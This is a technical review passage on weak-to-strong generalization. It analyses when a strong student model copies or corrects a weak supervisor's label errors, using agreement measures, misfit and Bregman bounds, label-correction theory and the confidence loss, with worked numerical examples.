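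PGR alone would be misleading here. In the two-feature example, the supervisor is right only 8% of the time on pairs where politeness hides the slight. A student that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, which would recover about half of the gap between the supervisor and a ceiling of 90%.

A useful experiment would use pairs of remarks on which labellers agree, with some of the labellers drawn from the people the remarks target. It would vary politeness and respect separately, so that in some pairs both remarks are equally polite and in others the more polite remark is the less respectful one. Researchers would report the accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling for each type of pair. If near-ties are the main problem, the supervisor's accuracy should fall towards 50% as the margin shrinks, regardless of politeness. If missed cues are the main problem, its accuracy should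 fall well below 50% on pairs where politeness and respect conflict. With 100 such pairs, a supervisor that was only guessing would rarely score below 40%.

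## Which supervisor mistakes the student copies

A student trained on a supervisor's labels copies some of the supervisor's mistakes almost unchanged but not others, even if the two kinds are equally common. For example, it may catch hidden slights that the supervisor misses. PGR alone is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, but a few extra measurements are.

### Measuring agreement

*Agreement* is the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Low agreement helps only if the student disagrees where the supervisor is wrong, so the experimenter should measure agreement separately on the examples the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong.

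Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two students each agree with it on 840.

| | Agrees where supervisor is right | Agrees where supervisor is wrong | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 660 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 78.0% |
| Second student | 588 of 700 | 252 of 300 | 63.6% |

The first student corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes and adds 40 of its own. The second corrects 48 and adds 112.

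Overall agreement sets a lower limit on shared mistakes. This supervisor answers 700 questions correctly, so if a student agrees with it on 840, at least 140 of the matching answers must be wrong, which is nearly half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Some shared mistakes are coincidences, because a question can be hard for both models. The strong ceiling provides a baseline, since it never trained on the weak labels. If the ceiling shares 30% of the supervisor's mistakes and the student shares 60%, the weak labels probably account for most of the difference.

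Errors in the test labels make copying harder to measure for preferences. Suppose a supervisor picks the better reply in 70% of pairs, and a random 20% of the test labels are wrong. The supervisor then disagrees with the label on 38% of pairs, including 14% where the supervisor is right and the label is wrong. A perfect student would agree with the supervisor on that 14%, so it would seem to copy 37% of the supervisor's mistakes.

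Burns and colleagues found that naively finetuned students agreed closely with their supervisors in classification, chess and reward modelling. The rate of agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for sticking to its own predictions, reduced agreement mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, the student agreed with the reference labels more often than with the supervisor.

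Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to reproduce its labels. Part of this trend may arise because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so fewer match the supervisor's by chance. Less copying did not guarantee better recovery. On the ChatGPT preference data, agreement also fell with student size, but performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed low.

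### Accuracy during training

Copying can also appear as a fall in accuracy while the student is still training. Experimenters can detect this by saving the student at regular intervals and scoring each version against reference labels. When Burns and colleagues did this for reward models, accuracy typically rose throughout training if the supervisor and student were close in size. If they differed greatly in size, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch.

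The student seems to learn the intended task first, as the salience argument predicts, and only later the supervisor's systematic errors, which it then repeats on the test set. Memorising particular examples over repeated passes, the usual form of overfitting, can't explain a drop in test accuracy during the first epoch, when every example is new.

In classification, stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, compared with 5 points for reward models. Stopping according to weak validation labels captured only about a third of the classification gain. The gains from stopping at the peak are slightly overstated, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

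The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important. In classification with large gaps between supervisor and student, using reference labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Le and colleagues tried early stopping on their Llama reward model for HelpSteer3, using validation data from the same dataset. The student's gain over its supervisor rose from 1.71 to 2.47 points, and PGR rose from 32% to about 47%. This means the student judged only about seven more of the 915 test pairs correctly. An overseer could use the method only if weakly labelled validation pairs identified a good stopping point.

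### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

In the synthetic experiment by Burns and colleagues described earlier, a student overcame random label errors but improved very little on a supervisor that used only some of the features. The student agreed with that supervisor much more often than the supervisor was correct. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

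In a third version, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the features. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Removing random errors could also make an ordinary experiment look better than it is. Suppose a supervisor's systematic mistakes alone would limit its accuracy to 75%, random errors reduce it to 65%, and the ceiling is 85%. A student that removes only the random errors scores 75% and has a PGR of 0.5, but it still makes all of the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

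Burns and colleagues then finetuned whole language models on artificial labels for several classification datasets. They flipped enough of the reference labels to match a real weak supervisor's accuracy, varying only which labels were wrong.

| Where the labels are wrong | What a student must learn to reproduce them |
|---|---|
| Where a real weak supervisor is wrong | The supervisor's particular weaknesses |
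| On random examples | Each wrong label by heart, since there is no pattern |
| On the longest prompts | To reverse its answer when the prompt is long |
| On the shortest prompts | To reverse its answer when the prompt is short |
| Where the ceiling model is least confident | To reverse its answer on the most doubtful questions |
| Where the ceiling model is most confidently correct | To reverse its answer on the most obvious questions |

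Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets of labels, even though they were equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students began to overfit much sooner than with a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

The two sets based on the ceiling's confidence separate mistakes on hard questions from mistakes on easy ones. Wrong labels on hard questions should lower the student's accuracy relatively little, because a student would miss many of those questions anyway. Wrong labels on easy questions contradict what a strong model represents most clearly, so they could lower accuracy more but should also be harder to learn.

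The student also affects how easy a mistake is to copy. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and copy the rule exactly. A linear probe on a pretrained model's representation of the text, trained on the same labels, becomes more accurate than the rule.

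A supervisor's accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of how well its student will perform. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases for an idealised linear student. The supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, because it copies only the errors it can represent. In the second case, the student is less accurate than its supervisors are on average.

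### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and then asking for the student's own verdict. With naive finetuning, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although several tasks still showed some recovery.

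The difference was that a student could now fit every label by repeating one word of the prompt. The weak labels were no less accurate than before, and the students had the same pretraining. Real supervisors' mistakes are rarely so easy to predict, though future models may predict human judgements very well.

### What the student still represents

A student that copies a mistake in its answers may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues tested this on some of the classification datasets by training linear probes on the student's final internal state. On the pretrained model, a probe trained on reference labels averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on the same labels gave 82%. Before finetuning, a linear probe therefore could not read out everything the model was able to learn.

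They then finetuned the model on weak labels before training a new probe on reference labels. The probe reached 78%, closing 6 points of the 10-point gap, and was noticeably more accurate than a student trained only on weak labels. Weak training therefore made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal state, even though some of the labels were wrong. The student may copy some mistakes in the last step, between internal state and answer, where a small correction could undo them.

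The probe needed reference labels, so the 78% is not a result of weak supervision alone. It is also unclear how much the weak labels contributed, because the comparison didn't include a model finetuned on random labels or only on the task text. The researchers suggest using weak labels to make a concept easier to read, then looking for a probe-based method to extract it without reference labels.

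### Similarity between supervisor and student

Researchers can construct label errors by hand, but most experiments use the mistakes a real supervisor makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes are unlike its own. They paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion, trained each pair on 15 classification tasks, and used the confidence loss throughout.

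Before weak-to-strong training, they compared each supervisor with its untrained student:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models' predictions match. Chance agreement is how often they would match if the models had the same accuracies but their mistakes were unrelated. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student 75%, chance agreement on yes-or-no questions is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If observed agreement is 0.79, similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4.

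Students improved more on tasks where similarity was lower, with a correlation of −0.85, but much of this correlation was due to differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity is a modest predictor, but an experimenter can calculate it before training the student. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the differences in improvement.

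Their measure of improvement also differs from PGR because it starts from the untrained student. The untrained students averaged 75.1%, and the supervisors, which had been finetuned on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. A student could therefore improve by an average of 4.1 points just by matching its supervisor. After training, the students averaged 82.5%, against 86.3% for the ceilings, so PGR calculated from these averages is 46%.

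Dividing the test questions by which models answered them correctly shows copying more directly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling was right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes on these questions. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of it may be chance, since a second ceiling trained with a different random seed would probably also get some of those questions right.

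The same study compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. This is consistent with the finding that larger students copy less, because the study compared models of similar ability, while the 2023 experiments widened the gap between supervisor and student. It suggests that using a supervisor almost as capable as the student could have a drawback that is easy to miss, since the two may share more mistakes.

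### Length, politeness and other easy biases

A preference for long replies should be very easy to copy, because a reward model can reproduce it by adding a small bonus for every extra word. In the test with errors on the longest prompts, students had to learn the more complicated rule of reversing their answer when the prompt was long, and they still learned it quickly. A preference for polite wording should be almost as easy to copy as one for length, since a large language model probably represents politeness well.

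A student may copy a supervisor's failure to notice a cue even more easily. In the earlier two-feature example, a student trained on the supervisor's random labels would penalise condescension only if pretraining had already linked it closely to bad replies.

Existing evidence supports parts of this argument. The reward model in *From Lists to Emojis* learned to prefer lists from very few pairs, but those labels were artificially added to ordinary preference data and did not come from a weak model.

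Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested biased supervisors on images. In one of their datasets, the background usually matches the type of bird, and only 5% of the original training images break this pattern. When the supervisor had trained on such unbalanced data, students outperformed it if their own images were equally unbalanced, but their gain shrank as more of their images broke the pattern. This is likely because the supervisor labels those images worst, so adding them gives the student more biased labels. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, adding images that break the pattern increased the gain.

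If preferences work the same way, developers could harm a reward model by collecting extra pairs in which the more polite reply is worse and having a supervisor biased towards politeness label them. The pairs would help only if the labeller noticed that the more polite reply was worse. But the image experiments trained only a classification head on frozen models, and a fully finetuned reward model might behave differently.

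Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that training favours fitting simple, systematic errors in feedback because doing so reduces the loss on many examples at once. In one small experiment, they finetuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted articles. An automated grader rated its even-handedness at 49.8%, compared with 82.0% for the original model. This shows that a model can readily pick up a slant from examples, but these were whole articles, not a weak model's preferences.

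In the second experiment, researchers rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with users about simple sums, even when the users were wrong. Its rate of false agreement was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards. Without the first measurement, a researcher could easily mistake this existing bias for a copied one.

Nobody appears to have isolated a length or politeness bias in a weak-to-strong reward model. The agreement figures from Burns and colleagues don't separate mistakes by type, and the datasets used by Le and colleagues differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one bias. Comparing equally accurate sets of labels would work here too. Researchers could make two copies of a set of reliable preference labels and reverse 20% of the labels in each, choosing the pairs where the worse reply is longer by the most words in one copy and random pairs in the other. They would then train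 a student on each copy and test both on new pairs in which the worse reply is much longer. A student that had copied the bias would usually be wrong on these pairs, while one that had averaged out the random flips should come close to the ceiling. The ceiling's mistakes would show how far the large model favours length without any biased labels.

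## Conditions under which a student beats its supervisor

The synthetic error tests suggested that a student copies the mistakes it can easily represent and averages out the rest. Theorists have expressed this idea as formulas for the student's error in simple models, but the formulas are exact only under assumptions that language-model finetuning often doesn't meet.

### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's gain to its *misfit*, how far its predictions remain from the weak labels after training. The theorem covers numerical predictions, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth.

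Write *f* for the true answers, *g* for the supervisor's predictions and *s* for the trained student's predictions. The supervisor's error on any input splits into two parts:

g − f = (g − s) + (s − f).

Squaring both sides and averaging over all inputs gives

supervisor error = misfit + student error + 2 × average of (g − s)(s − f).

The result depends on the last term. Suppose first that the functions the student can learn form a *subspace*, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a number, gives another function it can learn. A linear head on a frozen representation is an example. Training picks the function *s* in this class that is closest to *g*. At the closest point, no small change that the student can make reduces the misfit, so the average product of g − s with any function in the class must be zero. If the truth is also in the class, then so is s − f. The last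 term vanishes, and

student error = supervisor error − misfit.

The class may instead be only *convex*, which means that it contains every weighted average of two of its functions. The student may then be at the edge of the class, unable to move any closer to *g*. But it could still move a small fraction *t* of the way from *s* towards *f*, which would change the misfit by

−2t × average of (g − s)(f − s) + t² × average of (f − s)².

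Since *s* already has the smallest possible misfit, this change can't be negative. When *t* is tiny the second part is negligible, so the average of (g − s)(f − s) can't be positive. The last term in the earlier equation is therefore zero or more, and

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The error is a squared difference.
- The truth lies in the student's class.
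- The class is convex and stays fixed during training.
- Training finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs, with no early stopping or added penalty.
- The test inputs come from the same distribution.

However, the supervisor can be wrong in any way. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues relaxes two of the assumptions. If the best function in the class has a small error ε, and the student trains on only *n* examples, the guarantee weakens by one term proportional to √ε and others inversely proportional to the fourth root of *n*, so halving those others takes 16 times as many examples.

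### Equal supervisors, unequal students

Suppose a supervisor's errors lie in two unrelated directions, only one of which the student can represent. The supervisor is off by 1 in that direction and by 2 in the other, so its total squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. The student reproduces only the error it can represent, so its squared error is 1. If a second supervisor is off by 2 in the direction the student can represent and by 1 in the other, its total squared error is also 5, but its student's is 4.

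| | Larger error outside the student's space | Larger error inside the student's space |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1² + 2² = 5 | 2² + 1² = 5 |
| Misfit | 4 | 1 |
| Student's error | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 80% | 20% |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but one student has four times the error of the other. In the similar example from Li and Cai described earlier, the truth lay partly outside the student's space, which added 2 to the student's error in both cases. Such a student beats its supervisor only if the error it discards is larger than the part of the truth it can't represent.

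A large misfit does not guarantee a small student error. If a supervisor has an error of 20 and a misfit of 16, its student gains 16 but still has an error of 4. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest value of error minus misfit, which requires reference labels to measure the supervisor's error. In their experiments on synthetic data and molecular properties, gain and misfit were nearly equal.

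### What full finetuning changes

Most weak-to-strong experiments on language models update all the weights, so the student's representation changes during training and its class of functions is not convex. Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that most theory assumes frozen representations, although Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains by updating the whole model.

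Capacity is a more serious problem, because if the student's model class contains the supervisor's own predictions, the best fit is a perfect copy, and misfit and gain are both zero. Burns and colleagues expect this perfect imitation with unlimited data. A large student's gains must then come from whatever keeps it from reaching the best fit, such as limited data or early stopping, but the misfit theorem assumes that the student does reach it.

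Moniri and Hassani analyse one such limit in *ridge regression*, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. In their simplest case, the supervisor and student use the same features. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, it fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is optimal or too large, the student never does better than the supervisor.

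The right student penalty depends on the amount of data. With more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty works. With fewer, the penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can beat an optimally tuned supervisor if its penalties suit the task better, which pretraining might achieve by reducing the penalty on useful features.

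### From squared error to cross-entropy

Classification normally uses cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to *Bregman divergences*, a family of error measures that includes the squared difference. Each one starts from a bowl-shaped curve ψ. The divergence between *x* and *y* is the height of the curve at *x* above the tangent drawn at *y*:

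D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

If ψ(x) = x², this is (x − y)². If ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the true probabilities, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. The closest-point argument works for Bregman divergences too. If the class is convex and contains the truth, then, averaged over inputs,

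KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor).

This guarantee requires the student to minimise KL(student, supervisor), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(supervisor, student). If the supervisor gives a label 99% probability and the student gives it 50%, KL(student, supervisor) is 1.61 and KL(supervisor, student) is 0.64. Minimising KL(student, supervisor) therefore penalises the student much more for being uncertain where the supervisor is confident.

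Convexity is also harder to satisfy, because linear heads followed by a sigmoid do not form a convex class. The average of two sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted mixture of many heads, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of heads grows. With 100 heads, the gain closely tracked the misfit on language and image datasets.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a truth that the student can represent. They average over repeated training runs and obtain

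student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + residual.

The residual is zero when the student matches the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced it, rather than the prediction of the particular supervisor it trained on. Such a student removes whatever was peculiar to one supervisor's training run. If every run makes the same mistake, the average contains it too, and the student doesn't correct it. In practice the average can't be computed directly, so the condition is hard to check. A companion result covers the ordinary direction of training, but it measures the final error in the reverse direction as well.

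All these guarantees for classification concern loss, while experimenters usually report accuracy. Suppose a supervisor assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer and its student assigns it 60%. The loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 0.9, but both models are still wrong. A student can therefore satisfy the inequality even when its PGR is zero.

### Correcting wrong labels and filling gaps

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues instead start from the similarity between examples, giving each one a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels many of its paraphrases. If a student treats paraphrases alike, copying the wrong label would mean getting the paraphrases wrong too, which would raise its training loss.

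This argument needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same answer. The data must also have enough *expansion*, a number *c* that measures how well correctly and wrongly labelled examples connect. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels well enough, the bound within one true class is

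student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c),

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class, which must be below one half. With a supervisor error of 20% and disagreement of 15%, the bound is 8% if c is 0.9. It is 23% if c is 0.4, so the student may then be no better than its supervisor.

By the same reasoning, the student can do well on examples that the supervisor leaves unlabelled if those examples have enough labelled neighbours, with roughly the right proportions of correct and wrong labels.

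Lang and colleagues tested both effects on film reviews, with the earlier rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" as the supervisor and a linear probe as the student. The student's figures are the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error where it gives a label | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on the student's error there | 5% | 37% |
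| Student's error there | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the rule gives no label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. It also did much better than guessing on reviews with neither word. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from a single task with a very crude supervisor. The worst-case expansion is intractable to compute exactly, so the researchers estimated it by repeatedly training classifiers on different samples and keeping the lowest value.

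Language-model finetuning could violate either condition. The ordinary loss does not force a student to treat paraphrases alike. A model's mistakes may also cluster, so that a mislabelled example has mostly mislabelled neighbours.

### Limits on accuracy and calibration

Some bounds apply to almost any pair of models but are loose as a result. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's by a constant times √d, where *d* is the average KL(supervisor, student). Training reduces *d*, so the more closely the student fits its supervisor, the less it can outperform or underperform it.

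They derive a similar bound for *calibration error*, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On yes-or-no questions,

|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

If *d* is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.10. If the supervisor's calibration error is 5%, the student's could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The bound is tight only when the student copies its supervisor closely, and then it copies the calibration error too. Copying this error matters for reward models trained on soft labels, because an overconfident supervisor exaggerates the difference between replies.

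Yao and colleagues tested the bounds with old GPT-2 and Pythia models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, using pairs of replies labelled for harmlessness. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, so a more accurate supervisor did not always produce a better-calibrated student.

### Different mixes of training data

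In their study of spurious correlations, Liu and colleagues explain why balancing the student's images helped with some supervisors and hurt with others. Their theory uses linear regression and divides the data into a majority that follows a misleading pattern and a minority that breaks it, such as birds on an unexpected background. The student and supervisor can both represent the truth, so the student's advantage comes from using data more efficiently.

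In the simplest case, the models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Leaving out a common factor, the errors are

supervisor: k + D × (minority share in the test − minority share in the supervisor's data)²

student: 1 + D × (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the supervisor's data)².

Here *k* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups, and *D* measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. With k = 2, D = 20 and a balanced test, the formulas give these errors:

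| Minority share in supervisor's data | Minority share in student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

Averaged over groups, the supervisor's labels are most reliable when the groups appear in the same proportions as in its training data. In this simple case, the student can't represent the supervisor's group features, so it learns only that average. It therefore learns the most reliable version when its own data has the same mix of groups, and more data can't make up for a different mix. When the two models represent the groups similarly, the student's gain over the supervisor shrinks, and the best mix for the student can differ from the supervisor's.

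To reduce the damage from mismatched data, Liu and colleagues add a second round of training after ordinary weak-to-strong training. They select the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the weak labels for those examples. The loss in this round is (1 − p^q)/q, where *p* is the student's probability for the weak label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, a label to which the student assigns a 1% probability gives a loss of 1.8, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy, so a wrong label has less influence on a confident student.

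This method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across four image datasets, and it doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. When the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, the confident subset contained fewer minority examples, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. Even with minority examples discarded, average accuracy in the worst group also rose on the three datasets where it could be measured.

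### Why choosing a supervisor takes some clean labels

Li and Cai proved that disagreements among weak supervisors, such as different models or groups of annotators, are not always enough on their own to compare the supervisors, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

One example uses three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. The first supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the second predicts −2u + z − v. The student learns 2u + z from the first supervisor's labels and −2u + z from the second's. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

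| | Error if the truth is ½u + v | Error if the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical in both situations, but a different supervisor is the better choice in each. The misfit can't be used to choose between them either, because it is 1 for both students, although one does worse than its supervisor by 1 and the other does better by 3. Each student discards the *v* part of its labels, which is correct in only one case. The misfit theorem doesn't apply because the truth lies partly outside the student's class.

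Clean labels, meaning reference labels for a sample of inputs, supply the missing information. For any two students s₁ and s₂,

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = average of s₁² − average of s₂² − 2 × average of f(s₁ − s₂).

Unlabelled data is enough to estimate the first two averages, and only the last depends on the truth. In the example, the last average is +2 or −2, and an estimate from 16 randomly chosen clean labels would typically be about two standard errors from zero. The number of clean labels needed generally grows with the number of supervisors, the noise in the labels and the precision required, but not with the size of the student's representation. A few clean labels may therefore be enough to choose a supervisor even when they are far too few to train a good student.

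A random sample can still miss rare cases that matter. The theory also assumes squared error and a single linear training rule for all supervisors, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. But the basic difficulty isn't limited to linear models, because no method can distinguish two situations that produce identical observations.

### Applying the results to preference pairs

The misfit theorem also holds exactly for one simple kind of reward model, in which the student scores replies with a linear head on a frozen representation. The difference between two scores is then also linear, so the possible differences form a subspace. If the true differences lie in this subspace and training matches the supervisor's score differences under squared error, the student's error is again the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Ordinary reward models apply a sigmoid and cross-entropy and often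 update the whole network, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

The theorem implies that a student would not correct the earlier supervisor, which detected politeness but missed condescension. A student that can represent both qualities can also represent the supervisor's rule, so it averages out the random errors and copies that rule exactly. Any correction would have to come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as the link between condescension and bad replies learned in pretraining.

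The label-correction theory is harder to apply. Paraphrasing a clear factual error usually doesn't change which reply is better, but a small change of wording can remove a slight or create one, so close pairs may have neighbours with a different correct label. If a paraphrase keeps the slight, it probably keeps the polite wording too, and the supervisor will tend to repeat its mistake. The assumption that students are robust is also in doubt, because the reward models in *RMGAP* often changed their rankings when Zhou and Li reworded a request.

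The calibration bound applies to reward models with little change, since Yao and colleagues tested it on preference pairs with the usual sigmoid of the score difference. Applying the spurious-correlation results to reward models is more speculative. Pairs in which the more polite reply is worse could be the minority group, but nobody appears to have tested the theory's predictions on them. Retraining on confident examples could also remove the close pairs from which a reward model might learn subtle distinctions.

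Clean preference labels would have to come from people who can judge the replies reliably. If those people share a bias, the comparison will favour a supervisor with the same bias. If they disagree because their tastes differ, there may be no single correct answer for either supervisor to approximate, and the choice of labellers partly determines which supervisor scores higher.

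## Training methods that raise recovery

In naive finetuning, only the student's pretraining and a limited training run stop it from copying wrong labels. To raise recovery, a developer can change the loss, the size of the step between models, the student's starting point or the labels themselves. Some methods use no weak labels. None helps on every task, so the choice depends on the kind of task and on why the student falls short.

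### The confidence loss

For yes-or-no tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues has the best results. It gives the student a second target on each example, which is the student's own current answer rounded to yes or no. If *w* is the weak label, *p* is the student's probability of "yes" and *r* is the rounded answer (1 or 0), the loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(w, p) + α × CE(r, p),

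where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. This is the same as ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αr.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. Each update moves the student's log odds in proportion to the label minus the student's probability. In naive finetuning, that difference is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which pushes the student towards the supervisor's view. Now suppose the label also includes the student's own prediction, rounded to 1, with weight α. If α is 0.5, the label is 0.65 and the difference shrinks to −0.15. If α is 0.75, the label is 0.825 and the difference is +0.025, so the student's probability rises slightly, away from the supervisor's.

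The student's answers are not very informative at the start of training, before it has learned which task to perform. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Burns and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for rounding so that exactly half of each batch rounded to yes. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that predicted yes too often would receive too many yes targets and drift further towards yes. Under the adjusted threshold, if four answers had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two became yes and the other two no. This step assumes balanced classes, and for other datasets the developer would have to estimate the right share from the weak labels. The adjustment made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few.

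The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive finetuning, and the loss helped little or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size.

EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps with its smaller models. The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = .135). Chance alone would produce 16 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so the gains were probably small and some of the declines larger. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because EleutherAI estimates that the confidence loss also made little difference there for models of similar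 size.

Researchers also tried other ways to keep the student from fitting the weak labels too closely, without clear gains. EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and saw no consistent improvement after two rounds. Burns and colleagues got no significant gain from heavier penalties on large weights, from updating only a small set of added weights, or from losses designed for noisy labels. They also rewarded students for answering paraphrases the same way, which the label-correction theory described earlier suggests should help, but found no improvement on the datasets they tried.

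### Applying the confidence loss to preference pairs

The balancing step doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs. In classification, "yes" means the same thing for every example, so it makes sense to ask how often it should occur. For a pair, the equivalent answer is "the second reply is better", and how often that occurs depends on the arbitrary order of the replies.

The order in which two replies appear can change which one becomes the target. Suppose the threshold for a batch is 0.6, and the student gives reply B, shown second, a 55% chance of being better than reply A. That is below the threshold, so the target becomes A. If the order were reversed, the student would give A, now second, a 45% chance. That is also below the threshold, so the target would become B.

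A fixed threshold of 0.5 avoids this contradiction. A reward model that scores replies separately can't learn to favour the reply shown second, so it doesn't need balancing to prevent that. But it can learn to favour longer or more polite replies, and the confidence loss would reinforce that preference. Balancing can't prevent this, because nobody knows how often the longer reply should win.

The loss also turns near-ties into firm preferences. If the supervisor gives a reply 50% and the student gives it 55%, the blended label with α = 0.5 is 75%. Over many close pairs, this would exaggerate score differences, including on pairs where people want different things.

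Burns and colleagues tried a variant that avoids both problems. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the models give an answer probabilities of 30% and 80%, the target is 63%. Probabilities of 50% and 55% give a target of 55%, so the target stays close to even when both models are unsure. The variant helped on two language datasets, but much less than the main confidence loss. It would be easier to try on preference pairs because it needs no information about the rest of the batch.

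### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

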